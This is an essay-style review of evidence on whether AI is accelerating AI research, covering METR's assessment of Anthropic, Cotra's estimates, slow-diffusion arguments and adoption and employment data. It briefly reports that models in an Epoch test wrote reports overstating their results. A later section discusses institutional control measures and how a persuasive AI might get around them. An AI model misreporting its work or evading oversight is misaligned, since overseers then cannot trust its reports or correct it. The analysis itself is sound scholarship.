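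Some of the apparent acceleration since October 2025 could also be left over from an earlier speedup that began during METR's baseline period. In April 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original index, found that progress on three of the four measures it examined had sped up compared with a single straight trend since 2023. Reasoning models seemed to be the cause, as they brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than halfway through the baseline period, so the baseline mixes the slower trend with the faster one.

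METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

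Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of chips for experiments is the main reason to doubt a software explosion, but the public has only METR's conclusion on that question, without the analysis behind it. Even full publication might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

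Outsiders who relied on Anthropic's public statements would have arrived at a lower number. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

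The assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This surprise is a good reason to take the fast view more seriously than a year ago. But one would also expect a doubling from a very useful tool whose benefits soon level off, and one year of data cannot rule out this explanation.

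### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that they are working about ten times as fast. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her estimate takes three steps, each of which depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

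She first separates algorithms from hardware. In her model, overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, which are improvements in method that let the same chips achieve more. When two quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates roughly add. If each used to supply half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double, since half of one plus half of three is two. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the growth, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, then uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The calculation assumes a split between algorithms and hardware, which nobody has measured well.

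Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers alone will not speed up discovery by the same factor. Cotra models this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. Research output is then the square root of the product of labour and experiments. Without more experiments, a company needs four times the labour to double its output and nine times to triple it. Cotra uses these two figures as the ends of her range.

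The formula assumes a fixed value for how easily labour can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from company spending. A Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of substitution of one, which lies between their two estimates. With their higher estimate of 2.58 and the same equal weights, tripling output would take a little under six times the labour instead of nine. With their lower estimate of about zero, no amount of extra labour would triple output. If METR is right that AI has caused most of the acceleration, the zero case looks unlikely, at least for the kind of research Anthropic is doing now.

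The last step accounts for improvements getting harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Cotra assumes that hiring and extra computing power used to grow just fast enough to offset this. At twice the old pace, progress uses up ideas faster than hiring can offset, so AI has to speed researchers up more and more to make up the difference. After several months, she reasons, the speed-up must be above her range of four to nine, perhaps around ten, though she calls the number very uncertain.

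A small change in the starting figure changes the result greatly. The table applies her first two steps to some of METR's figures, assuming that algorithms previously supplied half of the growth and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
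| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of either 1.3x or 3x, and the two differ almost tenfold in what they imply about researchers.

Cotra finds some support in informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, in which staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. This figure is comparable with her estimate because both concern the speed of people rather than overall progress. But staff voted by adding emoji to a message, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers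 to such surveys. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would be more reliable, but many programmers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without it.

Cotra asks readers to picture "ten times" as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person, because its members have to coordinate. If the estimate is right, Anthropic probably could not have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

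She then argues that this could compound. Better AI would speed researchers up further, which would produce better AI, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive, and her own steps show why it might fail. On the assumptions in the table, an overall speed-up of two requires researchers to work nine times as fast as they did without AI, and a speed-up of four requires them to work 49 times as fast, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The key question is whether AI can deliver another fivefold gain. It might, since the most capable models are still improving quickly, but reaching an overall speed-up of two does not guarantee it.

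Mowshowitz says that a twofold speed-up puts Anthropic several months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. But the story's multipliers describe algorithmic progress, so the number to compare is Cotra's 2.5 to 3. OpenBrain reaches that level in January 2027, about three months after METR's assessment. So far, reality is only slightly ahead of the story if METR's central figure is right, and behind it if the true figure is 1.3. The steep part of the story, from March 2027 on, is still to come.

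### What AI can do without close supervision

A takeoff driven by AI research would eventually have to continue with little human help. According to company figures in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

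The 26% figure rose strikingly fast, but it accounts for only a small part of the speed-up that Cotra infers. If people spent no time on that 26% and as long as before on everything else, the same staff would do about 1.35 times as much work. To do ten times as much, they would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. That may be happening, since AI also helps with work that people supervise closely. But most of the gain would then come from people and AI working together, and people would still limit how fast the whole process could go.

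It is also hard to know what counts as a quarter of the work. If agents run many experiments that nobody would previously have bothered with, their share of the work rises without an equal gain in progress. Companies also naturally hand over the easiest work first. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation holds only if the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first ones were.

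Bot Mutiny reports that METR concluded from interviews that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent one.

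This result fits poorly with Patel's argument that AI research will follow the same path as mathematics. The task was close to his ideal case because the models could measure whether a method worked and try again, yet they recovered only a small part of the gain. The overstated reports are a further problem for automated research, because people must either check every claimed improvement, which makes their time the bottleneck, or risk having later work build on improvements that never existed.

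On the other hand, the test compares AI with a human success that the researchers chose in hindsight. Most human researchers who try to invent a better training method also fail, and a company could run thousands of AI attempts in parallel and keep the best. The test covered only one problem and two models, too few to show how often that would work. The result is evidence against the claim that these models could already replace a leading researcher, but they might still make one much faster.

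Kirgis and colleagues tested a different ability in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that other scientists had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and the judges had their own views of how to answer them. Even so, the study supports the idea that judgement is further from automation than coding is. An agent that can do all the engineering saves people a great deal of time, but someone still has to decide whether the experiment answers the question.

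Both studies used models that companies have since improved on, and tests of this kind go out of date within months. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score too well for the tests to show much further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who evaluated public models for METR, also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Saturated tests could hide further acceleration and push evaluators towards staff polls and internal metrics, which are harder for outsiders to check.

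*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the common inference that fully automated AI research would soon lead to AI superior to people in every field. It points out that the industry has been concentrating on coding and AI research. METR's central estimate is also limited to well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader real-world abilities is uncertain.

### Diminishing returns and the rising cost of progress

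Some sceptics accept that AI helps with AI research but deny that the effect is strong enough to sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, 9% per point against a required 15%. Naam adds that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are badly needed.

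Smith (2026) summarises Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in capability speeds up research less than the previous one, and faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

That last argument now looks weak. Naam published it less than six weeks before METR's assessment, and Epoch AI had already found faster progress on public measures in April. His other arguments hold up better, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not whether the loop could sustain itself. Cotra's calculation itself depends on diminishing returns, which is why she needs a tenfold speed-up of researchers to explain only a doubling of progress. She and Naam disagree mainly about how much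 further AI will speed up researchers.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a related case in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). As Smith describes it, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They also fit an economic model to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

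Rising costs do not rule out a fast takeoff, because the feedback condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find. But the finding does show that increased spending drove much of the past acceleration, so that acceleration is a poor guide to what would happen if budgets stopped growing.

METR's assessment leaves this question open. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that Anthropic uses for training, but AIs doing research also need computing power to run. If Anthropic's use of chips for this has grown anything like OpenAI's, AI could have caused 80% of the acceleration and still have depended on a rapidly growing supply of chips. Such a speed-up would slow down once the company could no longer expand that supply. But if Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right, investors might have to keep funding that expansion for only another year or two for a fast takeoff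 to happen.

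## The argument for slow change through institutions

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because a better model does not change the economy by itself. Companies have to turn the model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step has its own speed limit, and many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so an AI that improves its own design does not remove them.

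### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their stages from an established theory of how innovations spread. They keep invention and innovation as the first two stages and split diffusion into early adoption, when people and firms start using the products, and adaptation, when organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of them. Narayanan applies the four stages to software in his slides for a World Bank conference.

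| Stage | Example in software | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | AI code editors | Studies of how much the product helps people | Capable models can still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety comes first |
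| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms change slowly |

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gives a speculative example of adaptation. If agents could write ten-million-line programs without filling them with bugs, firms might make their own software instead of buying products that billions of people share, and software companies might have little left to do. He expects changes of this kind to take decades.

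Recent evidence has weakened the case for a limit on invention more than the case for the other limits. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI researchers follow fashions, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. They cited Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, treats conformity as a risk in every field rather than a special limit on AI. METR has since found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Fashion may still delay a fundamentally new approach, but it has not stopped progress with the existing one from speeding up.

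The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but that took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could put more cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to learn most valuable work slowly, as it learned to drive.

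The AI Futures Project objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more data than people do, and that nobody has shown this must remain true. This is a good answer on how quickly AI could learn to drive, but a weaker one on how quickly it could be proven safe. Society lets teenagers drive after a short test because it has a century of experience with human drivers. A new kind of driver must be shown to rarely cause serious accidents, and that takes a great many miles however quickly it learned.

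### Why electric motors took forty years

The standard historical example comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had spread widely without a visible rise in productivity. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have been just as puzzled about electricity.

Edison introduced a practical light bulb in 1879, according to MediaPost's *Edison Also Asked* (2007), which retells David's paper. Edison's first commercial power station opened in 1882 and served more than 500 homes by 1884 (Satell, *It Takes A Lot More Than A Big Idea*, 2016). But in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David found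 that the growth in electric motors could statistically account for about half of that acceleration.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long central shaft, which drove the machines through belts. Every machine had to stand near the shaft and run at the pace it set. *AI's three stage revolution* notes that if the shaft failed, the whole factory stopped. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor but kept the shaft and belts. This made power cheaper but did not change production.

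The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Workers could then run one machine without turning all the others, and builders could put up single-storey factories with machines arranged in the order of the work. Narayanan adds that firms had to change how they trained, hired and dismissed workers. He expects companies that treat AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for employees to be as disappointed as the owners who only swapped the engine.

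Some causes of the delay do not apply to AI. Owners had little reason to scrap steam plants that still worked, and electricity became cheap only after utilities had built large power stations. The first industries to electrify were mostly growing ones that were building new factories anyway. A law firm can start using a language model without a new building. The history supports the claim that the largest gains require reorganisation, but forty years is a poor estimate of how long it takes to reorganise around software.

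### Reliability, safety and unwritten knowledge

A model with 70% accuracy on a test might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. A firm can safely automate the remaining tasks if the failures are predictable, but if they are random, somebody has to check all of the model's work. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined can be used to distinguish the two cases.

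Even rare errors add up in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, if the errors are independent and it cannot correct them. Narayanan thinks that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: it is general-purpose, it works without supervision, and it does work where mistakes have serious consequences.

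Organisations are especially cautious where errors can ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why. It had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

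The AI Futures Project considers such examples out of date because doctors can now ask ChatGPT about a patient without involving the hospital, whereas in the 2010s the hospital had to buy and install each system. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of doctors' AI use is mundane, such as transcribing notes, and that doctors who ask AI for a second opinion remain liable for what they decide. These accounts are compatible, since AI can spread quickly as an adviser while organisations remain slow to let it make decisions. The largest economic effects would require it to make decisions.

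Companies are not always so careful. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the AI Futures Project describes as untested. Its owner withdrew it only briefly, and millions of people kept using it. Hospitals may move slowly because they fear liability, but fear of embarrassment evidently does little to slow consumer products.

AI also lacks much of the knowledge that jobs require. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, lists their reasons: firms keep valuable methods secret, privacy rules restrict access to records, and much of what employees know about how their workplace operates exists only in their heads. An AI that could keep learning on the job might pick up this knowledge as a new employee does, so this limit depends partly on how capable AI becomes.

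### Why faster coding does not mean faster software

Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that works for customers. Delivery includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. He says AI is speeding up only the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work.

If that is right, even instant coding would make the process at most 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks the other two thirds of the work may grow, since cheaper code means more products to plan and check. To gain more, a firm would have to reorganise the work around the new bottlenecks, much as factory owners reorganised their factories to benefit from electric motors.

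This conflicts with the evidence from Anthropic. Cotra estimates that AI has made its researchers about ten times as fast. If AI had sped up only a third of their work, they could be at most 1.5 times as fast. Her estimate is very uncertain, but even a doubling would exceed that limit. Researchers at an AI company may have less to deliver, because most of their experiments have no outside customers. Or AI may already be helping with the planning and checking that Narayanan considers out of its reach. If so, ordinary software firms should soon see similar gains.

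### How far physical experiments limit intelligence

Testing a medical treatment often requires thousands of patients and takes ten to fifteen years, so Narayanan argues that nobody can cure cancer purely by computation. He and Kapoor see a similar limit in economic policy and other social questions. Experiments in these areas affect people's lives, so both think societies should not let AI developers run these experiments freely.

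Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, imagines an agent that repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. β therefore measures the agent's intelligence. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that the next test succeeds is:

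β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one in ten candidate drugs works. An agent that picks at random has a β of zero, and one in ten of its trials succeeds. A perfect agent has a β of one and succeeds every time, so it finds working drugs ten times as fast. But each trial still takes just as long, and no drug reaches patients until its trial is over.

In Luuk's simulations, a perfect agent needed 9.4 units of time to make all the discoveries available to it when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took 100. He also simulated rules that require permission for certain steps. In a digital setting, an agent with a β of 0.9 finished 8.6 times as fast as one with a β of 0.1 without these rules, but only 2.8 times as fast with them. Both agents had to wait for permission, but the wait made up a larger share of the better agent's time because that agent wasted so little time on bad ideas.

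The model assumes much of its conclusion. Luuk's agent can choose what to test but cannot invent a quicker or more informative test, and inventing such tests is a large part of what good scientists do. He acknowledges that the model also leaves out how researchers build on earlier results. The model is still useful for its point that better judgement reduces the number of failed experiments but not how long the successful ones take.

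Luuk's conclusions also give the slow view only limited support. He defines "fast" as minutes to a couple of weeks, and he expects major breakthroughs to take months to years. That would rule out a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, at least where it requires new physical technology. It would not rule out a transition lasting a year or two, let alone show that change must take decades. Luuk also makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can be quick. AI research is mostly digital, so a shortage of chips limits it more than the pace of physical experiments does.

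### Diffusion and national power

If the later stages determine when a technology produces benefits, they may also determine which countries benefit most. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their essay. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* uses Ding's term "innovation fallacy" for the mistake of overlooking that a general-purpose technology affects the economy when firms across many sectors adopt it.

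Ding's main examples are past changes in economic leadership. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine-based manufacturing through much of American industry, helped by large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, but the United States used computers more widely and kept its lead.

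Narayanan applies the same reasoning to AI. He rejects the comparison between a race to AGI and the Manhattan Project because he thinks no single milestone would unlock the economic rewards. He thinks today's models have enormous potential that firms have not used, and could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved.

Ding's theory gives governments good reason to train engineers and help firms adopt AI, provided they have decades to benefit. Cotra raises the possibility that one country could gain centuries' worth of new weapons technology within months. Ding's theory is a poor guide to what would happen then, because in all of his examples people did the work of spreading the technology.

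### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

An AI system might be able to redesign an office itself, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. Second Thoughts suggests that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to adapt the job to them. The AI Futures Project similarly says that a lawyer can consult today's language models much as she would a paralegal. A more capable system could also write the software that connects it to a firm's records, interview employees about undocumented routines and draft new procedures.

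Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is different from diffusion. In the 1990s, people waited years for computers and internet access to become affordable, and many gained experience at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people must constantly decide whether to use them. They think this makes adoption feel dramatically faster when it is only slightly faster. They dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, because that is too little time for people to change how they work.

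People who expect slow change are right that access to AI alone changes little. But their evidence comes from AI that could not do much of the integration itself, so it doesn't show how long integration would take with AI that could do much of it. Some steps would still be slow, because AI can prepare the decisions but isn't entitled to make them. Managers have to give up authority, customers have to agree to new terms, and legislatures have to vote.

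Competition could speed up adoption. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast a technology spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. Second Thoughts gives the example of Uber, which disregarded taxi laws, and adds that countries with little regulation could also move first.

This is convincing for industries such as software, where a new firm can start quickly and customers can easily switch. It is much less convincing for hospitals, courts and air traffic control, where a newcomer needs permission to operate. Speed is not always an advantage either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. They also describe legal services as an arms race, in which productivity gains lead each side to do more without much benefit to society.

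### Progress inside AI companies

AI developers escape most of these delays when they use AI themselves. The AI Futures Project points out that developers are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can use their latest models immediately. They also have direct access to their own code and much of the knowledge their systems need. Apart from the developers, the only early adopters that matter much in *AI 2027* are the government and the military. AI could therefore become far more capable while most of the economy stayed the same.

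Narayanan replies that "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a model suggests many small changes to its own training, tests them automatically and keeps those that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning it is little more than automatically tuning settings, as researchers have done for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects near-term progress mostly in speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure. He argues that even a much greater success in the laboratory would not put everyone out of work, because firms would still face all the barriers to using the technology.

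But some of those barriers depend on capability. A year of rapid internal progress might produce an AI that is reliable and quickly learns unwritten knowledge from its colleagues, so firms would face fewer obstacles from the day of its release. Regulation and clinical trials would still take time. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in a footnote to their guide, where they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

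Slow adoption also offers little protection against deliberate harm. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but worries about its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. They base their case for safety instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on making society more resilient. Slow adoption by firms is therefore weak evidence about how soon AI could become dangerous.

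### Control as a product of institutions

The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut the red tape that slows it down. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same genes as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have accumulated knowledge and tools.

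On this view, AI gains power mainly when people give it access to money, machines or authority, and institutions can decide how much access to give. They can test systems before use, monitor them, limit each one's access to what its job requires, and use simpler, more trusted systems to supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market incentives to encourage control, since firms do not want AI they cannot direct.

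An extremely persuasive AI could get around many of these measures. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander, writing with the AI Futures Project, sees no reason to think evolution brought people close to the limit of such skills. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on training and tools than on biology, so better AI also improves what people can do. This argument holds only as long as people contribute something the AI could not do alone.

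Luuk offers a more practical defence. If a critical action requires approval from several people through separate channels, deceiving one of them is not enough. But he warns that companies have commercial reasons to remove approval steps, and that approval may come too late in digital systems that transfer money or change settings within seconds.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control is partly a recommendation, because they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to it. Narayanan thinks it would be dystopian for AI to own and run companies, even if its goals were good, and he expects that preventing this will take hard political work. Second Thoughts reduces their essay to a prediction that AI has no quick path to extraordinary general intelligence and a choice not to abandon safeguards for speed. Historical evidence about electricity can support the prediction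 to some extent, but it cannot show whether people will make that choice.

Institutions can also do more than slow a technology down. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over society without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret AI in conflicting ways and to organise for and against it, perhaps before the most powerful systems arrive. Such conflicts could redirect, reverse or suddenly interrupt the spread of AI. Adoption might then move quickly in some countries and stop in others, and an average based on earlier technologies would not predict either outcome.

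## How quickly people, firms and governments have responded so far

Claims about how fast AI is spreading usually rest on one of four measures: how many people have tried it, how many hours they spend using it, how many firms use it to produce what they sell, and how much more each worker produces. The number of people who have tried AI has risen very quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but there is little sign yet of a large rise in output per worker. Treating these measures as interchangeable can therefore make the change in a given year look much larger or smaller than it was.

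### Four measures of adoption

Statistics Canada's *The Weekly Review, July 27 to 31, 2026* reports that 35.9% of Canadian workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, in their job or business in the twelve months before March 2026. An earlier Statistics Canada survey found that the share rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025. Growth may have slowed since then, from 13 percentage points in ten months to about six in the next eight, though the two surveys may not be strictly comparable. These figures count occasional and daily users alike, so they don't measure how much workers use AI.

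The closest Canadian substitute for data on hours of use is the share of tasks for which people use AI. It is imperfect because someone could use AI briefly for nearly every task. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that only 11.6% of users applied it to most or almost all of their tasks. Another 63.5% used it for some tasks but not most, and the remaining quarter used it minimally.

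By these figures, about 93 of every 100 Canadian workers have heard of generative AI, and 52 know how it could apply to their current job. About 36 used it at work in the past year, 27 used it more than minimally, and 4 used it for most of their work.

Firms that use AI in production are harder to count because surveys define use differently. Roach's *Putting AI to work* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Canadian businesses use AI to produce goods or deliver services. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that over 90% of Canadian firms have adopted AI "in some form", but that only 2% of those adopters report seeing returns. Both adoption figures can be right only if the higher one counts much looser kinds of use or covers a different set of firms.

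The Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed about 7,000 firms between late February and early April 2026, and 67% of those with at least 20 employees said they used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Most were experimenting with it or using it to a limited extent, often for sales and administration. Smaller firms, which the figure leaves out, probably use it less, since adoption in the survey rose with firm size.

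The same survey found that only about a third of the firms had adopted predictive AI, an older kind used for tasks such as forecasting demand. Genre and Parpais explain that predictive AI often needs well-organised data and has to be connected to a firm's other systems, while employees can open a chatbot and start typing. The newer technology overtook the older one in a little over three years largely because it required so little change. That fits the slow view's claim that reorganisation takes most of the time. It also makes the 67% a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI agents that need access to their records and authority to act.

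The evidence on output per worker is the weakest of the four. In the French survey, 31% of the firms that used generative AI, or about a fifth of all firms surveyed, said they had already seen productivity gains. These are managers' impressions, and a gain of 1% counts the same as a gain of 30%. Signal49 also cites research by the bank TD that found AI had made no significant difference to Canadian productivity over three years. French firms expect larger gains in the next three years, but managers who have just invested in a technology tend to be hopeful about it.

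| Measure | Recent figure | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| People who have tried AI | 35.9% of Canadian workers | Any use of generative AI at work in the past 12 months |
| How much they use it | 11.6% of those users | Use for most or almost all tasks, in place of hours |
| Firms that use it in production | 19.2% of Canadian businesses | Use of any AI to produce goods or deliver services |
| Output per worker | 31% of French firms that use generative AI | The firm says it has seen productivity gains |

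AI's effect on output can lag far behind its use because the effect depends on several quantities multiplied together. Suppose that 36% of workers use AI, that they use it for a fifth of their hours, and that it saves a quarter of the time in those hours. The economy then saves 0.36 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 1.8%, of its working time. Only the 36% comes from a survey; the other two numbers are illustrative. If the number of users doubled in a year, the saving would rise by only 1.8 percentage points, to 3.6%. Output would rise only if workers used the saved time productively.

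The same arithmetic also supports the case for faster change. If all three numbers doubled, the economy would save eight times as much working time, or more than 14% of the total. A small effect on output today is therefore weak evidence that the effect will still be small in a few years, especially if models keep getting better at saving time.

Many people who don't use AI see no use for it. Liang reports that 56% of Canadian non-users said the technology did not apply to their work, and in France 38% of firms named a lack of uses as the main obstacle to using more AI. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on safety, liability and regulation. The survey answers could mean that today's AI can't do these jobs, or that nobody has worked out how to reorganise the jobs around it. Better models would fix the first problem but might not fix the second. In Canada use ranges from 65.6% in professional,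 scientific and technical services to 16.3% in hotels and restaurants, so some non-users are probably right that AI doesn't apply to their work.

### Employment and hiring

Employment records show what firms have done. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The paper ranks occupations by how easily language models could automate their tasks and divides them into five groups.

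They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is the gap between more and less exposed occupations, not a fall in employment. Since 2022, employment of young workers has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers each set of occupations had in 2022, the exposed ones now have about 89 and the others about 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

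The gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, and base pay did not diverge in the same way. Using Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. It was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. One possible explanation is that AI is good at what textbooks teach, which is most of what new graduates can offer, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

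Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the pattern when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap remains when they control for exposure to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

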